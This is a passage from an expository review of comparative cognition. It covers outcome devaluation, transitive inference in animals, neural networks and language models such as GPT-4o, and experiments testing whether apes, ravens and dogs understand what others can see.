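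A rat pressing a lever for sugar may be acting on a representation of sugar or out of habit, and the pressing alone is equally consistent with both. Outcome devaluation separates the two accounts by comparing rats made ill by the food they pressed for with rats made ill by a different food. The first group presses less, which a habit cannot explain if it is only a link between the lever and the press, with no information about the food.

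*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes an attempt by defenders of stimulus-response learning to close this gap. John Donahoe and colleagues proposed that the lever itself can call up the value of the food. A rat would then press less because the lever had become less attractive, without knowing what pressing does. The vending-machine task is a good test of this idea, at least in people, because both actions involve the same machine. A change in the machine's attractiveness therefore cannot explain why a person tilts it one way and not the other. Even Donahoe's proposal requires something in the rat that connects the lever with that particular food. Otherwise, becoming ill away from the lever could not change the lever's appeal.

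Devaluation does not show that the rat reasons, because an association between pressing and sucrose and another between sucrose and nausea would together produce the same result. But the state that links the two associations would still be an internal representation of the absent food.

The rat's representation of the sucrose might also be very bodily. Thinking of the sucrose could mean faintly tasting it again and then faintly feeling sick. Nothing in the 1981 experiment counts against this, and it would fit Barton and Barrett's view that sensing and thinking are hard to separate. Their argument is therefore stronger against representations detached from the senses than against representations in general.

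The objection is stronger for the jays. The 1998 experiment ruled out a simple difference in forgetting but not a learned rule about recency, and it tested only a handful of birds. The experiment in which jays learned about decay after hiding their food is much better evidence, because a rule fixed before they hid it predicts no change in where they search. Repeating that experiment with control trays, and with enough birds to allow for the usual dropouts, would test the memory account where its predictions differ most from those of the alternatives.

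## Transitive inference in animals and neural networks

Someone who hears that Alice is taller than Betty and that Betty is taller than Carol can tell that Alice is taller than Carol. Working out how two things compare from other comparisons that connect them is called *transitive inference*. It could help an animal avoid unnecessary fights. A monkey that has lost to one rival, and has watched that rival lose to another, could infer that it would lose to the second as well.

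Adams and Dickinson's rats combined two facts about a single food. Transitive inference requires the subject to combine several comparisons, and an internal representation would have to encode the order of the items. But pigeons pass the standard test, and so do small neural networks with no built-in information about order.

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children could not make transitive inferences until about age seven. Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso suspected that younger children could manage the logic but forgot the comparisons, which would make memory an auxiliary factor. In 1971 they trained children thoroughly on rods of different lengths before testing them. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains why they also used four comparisons instead of two. Animal researchers adopted the design.

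### Why the test needs five items

The experimenter puts five items, such as colours, in an arbitrary order from A to E. The subject sees two neighbouring items at a time and gets a reward for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D or D over E. Once the subject has learned all four pairs, the experimenter shows it B and D together for the first time. A subject that knows the order should choose B.

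Five is the smallest number of items that gives a new pair with no end item, B and D. Each of these was the right choice in one of its trained pairs and the wrong choice in the other. With three items, the only new pair is A and C, and the subject could choose A without connecting the two comparisons, because choosing A was always rewarded and choosing C never was. With four items, every new pair (A and C, A and D, B and D) still includes an end item. Even with five items, a subject that chooses A over E may only be remembering which of them was rewarded.

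The pair B and D therefore meets the validity criterion against one rival explanation, that the subject chooses by each item's own reward history. Whether it meets the criterion against other explanations depends on what they predict.

### Three accounts of the same choice

In the first account, the subject orders the items along a mental line and picks whichever is nearer the top. The second is plain associative learning, in which each item's value equals how often choosing it has been rewarded. The third is *value transfer*, which Lorenzo von Fersen and colleagues proposed in 1991. *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’* (Buckner, 2011) describes it as an account in which an item also gains some value from appearing beside a better-rewarded one.

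Suppose, for illustration, that the four pairs come up equally often and that each item receives an invented fraction, one fifth, of the total value of the item just above it.

| Item | How often choosing it pays | Value transferred from the item above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128 | 0.628 |
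| E | 0.00 | 0.2 × 0.628 = 0.126 | 0.126 |

Plain reward values leave B and D tied at 0.50. Value transfer puts B ahead by 0.072 because B was paired with A in training, and any transfer fraction below a half gives the same preference. An animal could therefore pass the test without having learned anything about order. This simple version has a weakness, though. C beats D by only 0.012, so an animal that chose by these values would struggle with that pair, which it had to master in training.

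### Pigeons, monkeys and rats

Buckner lists pigeons, rats and several species of monkey among the animals that have passed the five-item test. Many also show a *symbolic distance effect*, doing better on pairs whose items are further apart in the order. In a longer series, for example, B against F is easier than B against D. Michael D'Amato and Michael Colombo reported the effect in capuchin monkeys in 1990. Animals also tend to do best on pairs that include an end item.

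In 2003, Michael Van Elzakker and colleagues looked for a case where the accounts predict different results. They trained rats on six items, A to F, which gives two new middle pairs that include B (BD and BE). A subject that only applies the rule "choose the earlier item" should do equally well on both, but the rats preferred B much more strongly over E than over D.

Defenders of a mental ordering can reply that the distance effect predicts this, because E is further from B than D is. Van Elzakker and colleagues answered that the rats' preference for B over E was essentially the same as the preference for B over D in the five-item task. If the whole line has length 1, B and D are 0.5 apart with five items and 0.4 apart with six. As Buckner presents the argument, defenders of an ordering would have to attribute a 30% difference in response time to that difference of 0.1.

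The simple value-transfer calculation does no better. Adding a sixth item leaves B at 0.70 and D at 0.628 and raises E to 0.626, so B should beat D and E by almost the same margin. Michael Frank, Jerry Rudy and Randall O'Reilly published a considerably richer model of the rats' behaviour in a companion paper.

In a 2019 experiment on rhesus monkeys, Greg Jensen and colleagues put reward size in conflict with list order more directly. A monkey still had to choose the earlier item to get a reward, but correct choices of later items earned larger rewards. This made the monkeys less accurate, yet they eventually learned to choose by position in the list. An animal that preferred whatever had brought it the most juice would have chosen the later items instead. The monkeys might still have relied on learned values, provided those values reflected whether choosing an item had been correct rather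 than the amount of reward.

### Order from error correction

Values of that kind can end up in the right order without any transfer between neighbours. Suppose a learner gives every item a value, starting at zero, and judges each pair by the difference between its two values. The target is a difference of 1 in favour of the right item. In each round the learner goes through the four pairs and measures how far each difference falls short of 1. It then raises the right item's value by a tenth of the shortfall and lowers the wrong item's value by the same amount.

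| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| After round 2 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| After round 3 | 0.272 | 0.027 | 0 | −0.027 | −0.272 |
| In the long run | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In the first round, B loses as much against A as it gains against C. By the second round, A is ahead of B, so the shortfall on that pair is only 0.9, and B loses 0.09 against A but gains 0.10 against C. The reverse happens at the other end, and D falls below zero. After enough rounds, the values are evenly spaced and the learner prefers B to D, with a difference of 2 between their values.

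This rule also reproduces the pattern in the rats, at least early in training. After three rounds with six items, B leads E by 0.054 and D by only 0.028, while in the five-item series B leads D by 0.054. The match is loose because the rats had learned all their pairs, while the learner has barely begun to tell C from D after three rounds. With more rounds, B's lead over D in the longer series catches up with its lead in the shorter one. Van Elzakker and colleagues conceded that the rats would also do better on B versus D with more training.

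Samuel Lippl and colleagues (2024) showed that transitive choice follows from a much more general preference in learning systems. Many different sets of connection strengths, or weights, would let a network answer the four trained pairs correctly. Some of them store each pair separately and give no basis for choosing between B and D. But common training methods favour weights with a small *norm*, the square root of the sum of their squares. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain how this produces transitive choice in a linear model, which adds up separate contributions from each item. Minimising the norm pushes the model towards one number per item. If A's number is larger than B's and B's is larger than C's, then A's is larger than C's. The distance effect follows too, because the numbers of distant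 items differ more.

Most networks represent the pair as a unit as well as representing its two items. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, measure this with a quantity α, which is 0 if the network represents the two items entirely separately and 1 if it represents only the combination. At α = 1 the network is a lookup table and cannot infer the order of B and D. A typical network with one hidden layer has an α between 0 and about 0.3, so it still learns a ranking.

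*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) extends the argument to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A penalty on large weights must favour arranging the items along a single line, assuming that the network computes the comparison as a linear function of the items' internal codes.

### An order with an exception

A ranking cannot represent a circular set of comparisons. For example, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, and no assignment of one number to each can reproduce all three results. People and animals can learn such sets, so they must be able to store something besides a ranking.

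Cheng and Lippl's task requires both memorisation and transitive inference. The learner sees seven items in order from A to G, with the exception that E beats C. This creates a loop in which C beats D, D beats E and E beats C. The learner should memorise the loop and still infer that B beats F, because B ranks above the loop and F below it. Their real-world example is Texas Hold'em poker, where most comparisons of the odds between starting hands are transitive but some form loops.

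They solved the task exactly for a simplified network that learns only its final layer of weights. If r is the rank that the network gives to each item, its preference for item j over item k is:

- for a pair it has not seen: r_j − r_k
- for a trained pair: m × y + (1 − m) × (r_j − r_k)

Here y is the trained answer, +1 or −1, and m = α / (α + 1/c) is the share of the response to a trained pair that comes from memory. The value of c is larger when the penalty on large weights is weaker. With α at 0.15 and c at 10, m is 60%. A stronger penalty, with c at 1, cuts m to 13%, and the network may then fail to learn the exception.

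When α is 0, the network only ranks the items. It gives C, D and E the same rank, gets B over F right and fails to learn the loop. When α is between 0 and 1, the ranks usually rise through the loop when they should fall. If they rise far enough, F ends up above B. The network then gets every trained pair right but makes a systematic mistake on pairs it was not trained on. A simple mix of a ranking and a lookup table would not make this mistake, because neither makes it alone.

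### Association and cognition

All of these models learn by adjusting links or values, so they could be called associative. Buckner thinks that inferring from this label that transitive choice requires no cognition relies on an ambiguity. "Associative" can describe a process in an animal, usually to mean that the process is not cognitive, or it can describe a model built from nodes and links. A model built from nodes and links may accurately describe a cognitive process, just as a description of neurons may. A model's notation is little help in determining whether the process it describes is cognitive. For example, researchers have written the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning, as symbolic rules in a programming language without changing its predictions.

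Buckner also objects to tests becoming "unmoored" from the hypotheses they were designed to distinguish. The five-item test distinguished the use of a mental ordering from the use of reward values alone. Other researchers then added value transfer to the associative model, and the new model passed. The test therefore does not distinguish a mental ordering from the amended model, but this does not mean that animals that pass use a non-cognitive process. The amended model might describe a cognitive process, or it might not describe any real animal.

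In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, Buckner proposes that cognition is a natural kind, like metal. Metals tend to conduct electricity, shine and bend because of how their electrons are arranged, but a substance can be a metal without having all these properties. On this theory, cognitive processes likewise tend to share eight kinds of flexibility, including sensitivity to context, quick learning on new problems and the ability to stop a response when circumstances change. Ordering items along a dimension is also one of the eight, but a process that showed none of the other seven would probably not count as cognitive.

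Buckner applies the theory to Frank, Rudy and O'Reilly's model, which they offered as an associative alternative to reasoning. The model passes only because a part that imitates the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, encodes combinations of stimuli. An animal with such a system should also be flexible in several other ways, so Buckner counts the model as a lower-level description of cognition. Jeffery Dusek and Howard Eichenbaum provided some support for the hippocampal part in 1997, when they reported that rats with damage to the hippocampus's connections learned the trained pairs but failed on B and D.

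Whether a process is cognitive in Buckner's sense is a wider question than whether the learned values represent the order. The values 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 carry information about the order, guide choices between items that the learner has never compared, and would be wrong if learning had failed. They are therefore an internal representation in the sense used for the rats and jays, even though they arose by error correction.

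The case that the totals in the value-transfer table represent the order is weaker, because they follow the order only while reward does too. If the experimenter presents the pair DE three times as often as each of the other pairs, choosing D is rewarded 75% of the time. D's total then rises to 0.878, above B's 0.70, although the order has not changed. Error-correction values that had already settled would not change, because there would be no shortfall left to correct.

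There is evidence that people form an internal ranking of items, which can be wrong. *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input* describes participants who saw identical comparisons but formed different rankings. Each person's ranking was stable and self-consistent, even where it differed from the true order. Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields showed that the similarity between a person's brain responses to different items matched that person's own ranking and not other people's.

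### Signatures, and when two mechanisms share one

A subject could pass the B and D test by any of several mechanisms. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues call this kind of underdetermination a many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. They contrast *success-testing*, or testing whether the subject solves the task, with *signature-testing*, or looking for a mechanism's signature.

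Animals can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. In an old study, chimpanzees had to choose the picture that matched one they had just seen, and they were right more than 90% of the time. Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, report that further controls showed no general matching strategy and that the chimpanzees had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose.

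The symbolic distance effect is a good candidate for a signature of ordering, and Buckner calls it a side effect of how a subject represents information. Suppose neighbouring items sit one unit apart on an inner line, and the subject reads each position with a random error whose standard deviation is one unit. The errors on two items combine to a standard deviation of √2. For items d places apart, the probability of a right answer is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so accuracy rises with distance. A subject that reasons step by step from A to B to C should instead become less accurate with distance, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. The last column assumes that each step succeeds 95% of the time and that a single mistake makes the answer wrong.

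| Distance between the items | Comparing positions on a line | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 92% | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 4 | over 99% | 81% |

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, used feedback to teach forty participants one order of seven items. The participants then answered questions about those items from memory, and about new items whose neighbouring comparisons were on the screen. As the distance between two items in the order grew, accuracy rose for familiar items and fell for new ones. Response times rose steeply with distance for the new items but did not change significantly for the familiar ones. People apparently read a stored order for familiar items and work through the comparisons for new ones.

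The distance effect therefore distinguishes a stored order from step-by-step deduction, but it does not distinguish a mental line from values learned by error correction, because accuracy in both cases depends on a noisy difference between two numbers. Two mechanisms produce the same pattern of results whenever the same quantity determines their errors under the test conditions. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to find a condition that affects them differently, as Jensen and colleagues did by making reward conflict with order.

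Simulated networks can help to find such conditions. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* describes trained networks that all generalised perfectly but used different solutions, which predicted different behaviour. When people did a version of the task that required them to hold items in working memory, their behaviour was inconsistent with a class of networks that used one intuitive solution.

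In *Animal Minds*, Halina (2024) endorses signature testing and argues that the field should also draw more on neuroscience and biology. In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, Halina argues that researchers need a richer set of cognitive hypotheses, because a sufficiently powerful form of associative learning can explain success on the standard causal-reasoning tasks. Signature testing and richer hypotheses depend on each other, since researchers can't look for the signature of a mechanism that hasn't been described in any detail.

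### Transformers that learn in two ways

A transformer can learn slowly, by changing its weights during training (*in-weights learning*), or quickly, by using information in its input (*in-context learning*). Geerts and colleagues compared the two on transitive inference, using small transformers trained from scratch and images of handwritten characters as the items.

For in-weights learning, the researchers fixed one order of seven images and trained the network on neighbouring pairs. The other examples in its input were random and uninformative. The network did better than chance on pairs at every distance in the order, and was most accurate on distant pairs and pairs that included an end item. The main direction of variation inside the network arranged the pairs by how far apart their items were and which came first.

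For in-context learning, the order changed with every example, and the input listed the results for all the neighbouring pairs before the question. The network had to use this list because there was no fixed order to store. It learned to answer questions about neighbouring pairs very well but showed no transitive inference on non-neighbouring pairs. It beat chance on pairs with an end item because an item that appears in only one comparison must be at one end. Such pairs are useless in animal experiments for the same reason.

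Geerts and colleagues examined the inside of this network and found that it answered each question by finding the same pair earlier in the input and copying the answer given there. They then disabled parts of the network. The better a part was at finding the matching pair, the more it helped performance when they left it active alongside one other essential part. These results are much more direct evidence of the mechanism than accuracy alone.

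In-context learning could produce transitive inference. When training included questions about distant pairs, the network learned to answer them, though without a distance effect. In a third version, the researchers first trained the network on linear regression problems, in which it had to infer a linear rule from a few examples. It then made transitive choices from the listed comparisons, showing a distance effect and an advantage for end items, and the matching circuit was absent.

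These results also complicate the competency criterion. A network trained only on neighbouring pairs has no evidence that the relation is transitive, and it can answer every training question correctly without assuming that it is. Geerts and colleagues therefore regard transitive choice after such training as a sign of a learner's biases rather than a capability. The same argument applies to a pigeon, because its training pairs are equally compatible with D beating B. Choosing B shows how the pigeon tends to generalise, and failing to choose B would not be a logical error.

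### Testing GPT-4o like a pigeon

Rane and colleagues gave several versions of the task to OpenAI's 2024 language model GPT-4o. In the main written version, the prompt listed six comparisons between seven items, and the model had to compare every possible pair. The items were animal names ordered by real size, animal names in the reverse order, or random strings of characters. The prompt used either the words "bigger than" or the symbol ">".

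The last version followed the procedure used with animals. GPT-4o was given two unrelated words at a time, chose one and was told "correct" or "incorrect". It received each of six neighbouring pairs ten times and learned them within three to five trials. The experimenters then tested it on new pairs of words from the middle of the series, and repeated the procedure with ten different arrangements of the words.

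| Version of the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple written question, A against C or B against D | 100% |
| Animals in their real order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Learning from feedback, new pairs | 40%, about chance |

The drop from 97% to 78% suggests that the model's prior information about animals interfered with its use of the information in the prompt. Its success with random strings shows that it could also use comparisons between items with no prior order. Rane and colleagues conclude from the overall pattern that GPT-4o lacks a generalisable ability for transitive inference.

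The feedback result supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to. GPT-4o's weights did not change during the task, so it learned the pairs in context. Geerts and colleagues' small network also failed to generalise when it learned neighbouring pairs in context. GPT-4o may have been able to combine comparisons, but nothing in the procedure indicated that the words formed an order or that the six pieces of feedback were comparisons on one scale. A useful control would state that the words form a ranking and leave everything else unchanged. If accuracy then rose, an auxiliary factor would have caused the original failure.

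Distance effects in language models also depend on where the information comes from. In the written versions, GPT-4o did better on distant pairs. Russin and colleagues asked models about real orders, such as countries by population, with no comparisons in the prompt, and about invented people whose heights the prompt compared. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for the real orders but fell for the invented ones, the reverse of GPT-4o's result. When the models could reason in writing first, they did better on the invented orders, and in 18 of 19 models more distant pairs required more reasoning.

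It is not clear why GPT-4o differed. The two studies used different prompts and items. A distance effect in context could come from a ranking that the model forms as it reads, or from a cue in the prompt's layout of the comparisons. Geerts and colleagues found that wording also affects large models. The models gave more transitive answers when told to picture the items along a line than when told to picture them in a circle, especially when the stated order conflicted with real-world facts.

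Training that changes a language model's weights would more closely match the pigeon's training. Cheng and Lippl did this by further training language models on ordered relations. The models then chose transitively on new pairs, and when the training set contained an exception, they made the kinds of systematic mistakes that the theory predicted.

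## Apes and what others can see: separating theory of mind from behaviour-reading

What another animal sees or believes is hard to study because no one can observe it directly. In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees infer such states, and coined the phrase "theory of mind" for the ability. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man with a problem, such as food out of his reach, and let her choose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She usually chose that one, and Premack and Woodruff thought she understood what the man wanted. But she might have been solving the problem for herself, or picking an object that belonged with the scene, such as a key with a lock.

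In their commentaries on the article, the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman suggested testing whether an ape could predict what someone with a *false* belief would do. When a belief is true, the facts alone are enough to predict the believer's behaviour. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the best-known version for children, the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket is not just reporting where the marble is.

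False-belief tests rule out predictions based on where the object really is, but not behaviour-reading. The psychologists Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman pointed out that a subject could correctly predict where Sally will look by using a simple rule, "people look for things where they last saw them". The clearest versions of the task also depend on language, and believing is a more complicated state than seeing. Much of the research on apes has therefore tested whether they know what others can see.

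### Begging and competing for food

*Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (Povinelli, 2020) describes experiments from the 1990s in which seven chimpanzees begged for food from one of two people. When one person faced them and the other faced away, they immediately begged from the one facing them. When both people faced them, one with a blindfold over the eyes and the other with one over the mouth, the chimpanzees begged from either. They learned most such distinctions within about 4 to 20 trials. Povinelli and Timothy Eddy took this to mean that the animals were using faces and postures to predict who would give them food. Other researchers replied that begging is a cooperative task, and that chimpanzees might do better in competitive ones.

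Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues reported such a test in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), where "conspecifics" means members of the same species. They released a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee into an area with two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. Dominants took nearly all the food they could see and reach, while subordinates often got the hidden piece.

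A subordinate could choose the hidden food by watching where the dominant went and going elsewhere. To rule this out, the experimenters gave subordinates a small head start in some trials, so that they had to choose before the dominant entered. The subordinates still preferred the hidden food. According to Povinelli, they also tended to head for opaque barriers rather than transparent ones, so they were not simply seeking food near a barrier.

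Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to repeat these results with seven chimpanzees in eight experiments. The subordinate chimpanzees again got more of the hidden food, but this is weak evidence because a dominant that takes the visible piece and leaves will leave the hidden one behind. A better measure is which piece the subordinate approaches first, and here Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli consistently failed to find a preference for the hidden piece. Even the animals that tended to approach hidden food first did not distinguish between barriers that blocked the rival's view and barriers that did not.

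The two teams had measured the first choice differently. In the original study, which involved nine subordinates in 27 pairs, two experimenters agreed on the spot, without video, which way the subordinate was heading. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli recorded which piece of food the subordinate reached for or touched, because their chimpanzees often walked straight over one piece on the way to the rival's door.

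Braeuer, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, found the preference for hidden food again, but only in some layouts. They suggest that the space affects how intensely the animals compete, and so which strategy they use. The preference seems to be real but easily disrupted, so it is hard to learn much from a single failure to find it.

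### Povinelli's objection

Even a perfectly reliable preference would not show what the subordinate knows about its rival. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, illustrates the problem with two imaginary chimpanzees, Al and Bert. Al may use the daylight, Bert's open eyes and the clear line between Bert and a predator to judge that Bert can see it. If Al has a theory of mind, he thinks of Bert's seeing as a further fact, distinct from these conditions, that explains why Bert runs away.

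Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in 2003 and 2004 that the usual experiments cannot reveal whether an animal infers this further fact. Their argument has five steps:

1. No animal can observe another's seeing directly. An ape that attributes seeing has to infer it from cues such as open eyes, the direction of a face and the absence of a barrier.
2. The ape must therefore represent those cues, in a form general enough to recognise them in new situations.
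3. An ape that lives with others can also learn what they usually do when the cues are present, such as go for the food.
4. With that knowledge, it can predict a rival's behaviour directly from the cues. An ape with a theory of mind goes from the cues to "he sees it", and from there to the same prediction.
5. The two apes will therefore behave alike in any experiment that requires them to predict behaviour from what they observe.

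In 2020 Povinelli renamed this the *Asymmetric Dependency Problem* and applied it to other unobservable things, such as force and weight. *First-order* representations are about things an animal can perceive, and *higher-order* representations are about things it cannot. Higher-order representations depend on first-order ones, but not the reverse. If first-order representations are enough to explain an animal's success, that success gives no reason to think the animal has higher-order ones too.

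Povinelli argues that extra controls do not help, because removing every cue a behaviour-reader could use would also remove the cues a mind-reader needs. Novel objects do not help either, because a chimpanzee that has learned to crack pecans will know what to do with a walnut, and one that has learned about barriers will not be confused by a new barrier.

Povinelli offers a seven-step check for any experiment. In outline, a critic lists everything the animal could perceive and might already have learned, writes out the researchers' argument for a higher-order state, and then deletes that state from the argument. If the remaining steps still predict the result, the experiment has not shown that the state is necessary. Povinelli reports finding no study that passes.

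This objection concerns what chimpanzees' internal representations are about, not whether chimpanzees have them. Povinelli's behaviour-reading ape has many representations, some quite abstract, and Heyes likewise warns against treating the debate as a contest between theory of mind and simple learning.

The third step is the weakest. An ape *could* learn a rule that predicts the result of any given experiment, but it may not have had the experience needed to learn it. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, object that researchers rarely have evidence that the animals had the necessary experiences. Povinelli replies that chimpanzees spend their whole lives watching one another. An experimenter can resolve the disagreement only by using a cue that the ape has never seen anyone respond to.

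### Heyes's proposal

Heyes had already proposed a way to do this. A chimpanzee would first try on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue, and find that it could see through only one pair. From a distance, the pairs would differ only in rim colour, and the colours would be swapped for half the animals. The chimpanzee would not see anyone else wearing either pair before the test. It could therefore use rim colour to work out what a wearer can see only by applying its own experience to someone else.

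The test would build on an existing task in which two trainers start in the room, but one leaves before a third person hides food in one of four containers. Each trainer then points to a container, and the chimpanzee learns to follow the advice of the one who stayed. In occasional test trials, both trainers stay but wear goggles, one pair of each kind. A chimpanzee that understands seeing should follow the trainer who could see through the goggles.

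Heyes would reward either every choice in these test trials or none, so that the animal could not learn during the test which colour to follow. The table shows what different accounts predict when an ape chooses which of two barriers will hide food from a rival.

| What guides the ape | One barrier looks opaque, the other transparent | The barriers look alike except for colour, but the ape has seen through one |
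|---|---|---|
| It attributes seeing, using its own experience | Prefers the food behind the opaque barrier | Prefers the food behind the barrier it could not see through |
| It uses rules learned from watching others | Prefers the food behind the opaque barrier | No preference, because it has never watched anyone behind either barrier |
| It learns during the test which choice is rewarded | No preference at first, then whichever choice is rewarded | No preference at first, then whichever choice is rewarded |

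The first two accounts differ only in the last column. A preference there from the first trial would also count against the third account. Heyes did not expect the design to be flawless, and recommended also giving it to children alongside an established theory-of-mind test, to check that the same children passed both.

Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks tried a version with 18-month-old infants in 2008. Some infants wore an ordinary blindfold, and others wore a trick blindfold that looked the same but was see-through from close up. Infants who had worn the trick blindfold were more likely to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult. Vonk and Povinelli reported in 2011 that chimpanzees failed a version using buckets with either opaque or see-through visors.

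### Masks and boxes

Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda in two ways. In the first experiment, 25 chimpanzees spent eight minutes learning about a mask on a handle, which was either opaque or made of see-through fly screen. An experimenter then held up a mask and turned her face towards a toy on one side. The chimpanzees looked towards the correct side in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. They were following the turn of her head and ignoring the mask.

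In the second experiment, a chimpanzee could try to steal food from two boxes, each containing a piece of banana. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a screen lid, and a coloured frame marked one of the lids. The chimpanzee could see through the screen when the lids were raised, but both lids looked opaque from its side when closed. The experimenter opposite could still see through the closed screen, and she pulled the food away if she saw the chimpanzee's hand in a box.

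Nineteen chimpanzees began training and 18 reached the test, where each had 24 trials in each condition. They chose the truly opaque box about 56% of the time, significantly above chance. When the alternative was a visibly transparent box, they again chose the opaque one about 56% of the time. They had no reliable preference when the experimenter left the room.

The chimpanzees chose the opaque box an average of 56% of the time, or 13 to 14 times in 24, compared with 12 expected by chance. Karg and colleagues think the task may be close to the limit of what chimpanzees can do. They departed from Heyes's design by letting chimpanzees keep food only from the opaque box, so the animals could have learned to choose it during the test. The chimpanzees' choices did not improve between the first and second sessions, which is evidence against such learning, but improvement would be hard to detect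 when the whole effect is one or two choices per animal.

### A false belief behind a barrier

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), combined Heyes's idea with a false-belief test. They randomly assigned 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans) to learn about one of two white barriers. Both looked opaque from a distance, but one was see-through from close up. Every ape then watched the same kind of video while an eye tracker recorded its gaze:

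1. A character in an ape costume hides an object in one of two boxes while a man watches.
2. The man goes behind the barrier.
3. The character moves the object to the other box, then takes it away altogether.
4. The man comes back and reaches towards the middle, between the two boxes, for six seconds.

If the man could not see through the barrier, he should still think the object is in the first box, but if he could, he knows it has gone. The researchers predicted that apes would look more at the first box only if they had experienced the barrier as opaque. They scored each ape as (T − D) / (T + D), where T and D are the times it spent looking at the first and second boxes. An ape that looked at the first box for two seconds and the second for one would score 0.33.

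Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during those six seconds, 13 in the opaque group and 17 in the see-through group. The opaque group looked significantly more at the first box, while the see-through group had no reliable preference, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). But the groups did not differ in which box the apes looked at first.

The main advantage of this design is that the man behaves the same way in both conditions. The rule "people look for things where they last saw them" cannot explain a difference between the groups unless an ape also has some way to judge what he saw. Heyes had objected to a similar study with infants, arguing that infants who had experienced a see-through blindfold might find it less distracting and so notice more of the story. Kano and colleagues found no difference between their groups in attention to the barrier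 or the object's movements.

The evidence is still thin. The result depends on one of two measures and on fewer than two-thirds of the apes. It is consistent with the team's earlier work, in which apes also looked towards the place where an actor falsely believed an object to be. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) adds evidence from a test in which apes had to act rather than look. But researchers who tried to repeat the looking test with people generally failed when they used Kano and colleagues' sequence of events. They had more success with a variant in which the actor watches the object move to the second box and leaves before it disappears.

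### Ravens at a peephole, dogs at a tunnel

Ravens hide food and steal from one another's stores. When another raven is watching, they finish hiding food faster and return less often to improve the hiding place. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) used this behaviour to test whether ravens know that a bird they cannot see might be able to see them.

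Each raven hid food in a room with two windows into the room next door. The experimenters could open or cover these windows. The birds then learned to look through a small peephole in a window cover and watch a person hide cheese next door, so that they could find it afterwards. In the test, the experimenters covered the windows, left one peephole open and played raven sounds from a loudspeaker next door. That room was empty, so the subject had no other bird's gaze to follow.

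Nine of the ten ravens took the test; the tenth was afraid of the peepholes. With a peephole open, the ravens finished hiding food faster and returned to improve their stores less often than when they could hear other ravens but every opening was closed. Neither measure differed significantly from when the windows were open. But with nine birds and two peephole trials each, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and the difference in hiding times was close to significant.

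The researchers also looked at whether the ravens hid food in the parts of the room that a bird at one peephole could not see. On average, the ravens made 2.78 stores out of view and 1.78 in view, but the difference was not significant.

*An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes the peepholes as a substitute for Heyes's goggles. They are not quite equivalent, because an open peephole is visibly an opening, unlike a coloured rim. The ravens already guarded their food when a window was open, so they might have treated the peephole as a small window without using their experience of looking through it. Researchers could check this by testing ravens that had never used the peephole. If those ravens guarded their food just as much, the training would not explain the result.

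In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) tested 92 pet dogs in two kinds of task. In both, the dogs first learned that one of two differently coloured tunnels contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. The dogs were no more likely to follow an experimenter's gaze through the transparent screen than through the opaque one, and they did not prefer to steal food from the place she could not see.

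Before the gaze-following test, the researchers checked whether the dogs remembered which screen was transparent. An experimenter sat out of sight and made chopping noises, and 23 of the 32 dogs that went on to the test first approached the tunnel that would let them see her. The dogs therefore remembered, at least as a group, which counts against forgetting as an auxiliary factor that might have explained their failure. Karg and colleagues had no such check for their masks, so their chimpanzees may have failed to learn which colour went with which mask.

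### Seeing, or a clear line of sight

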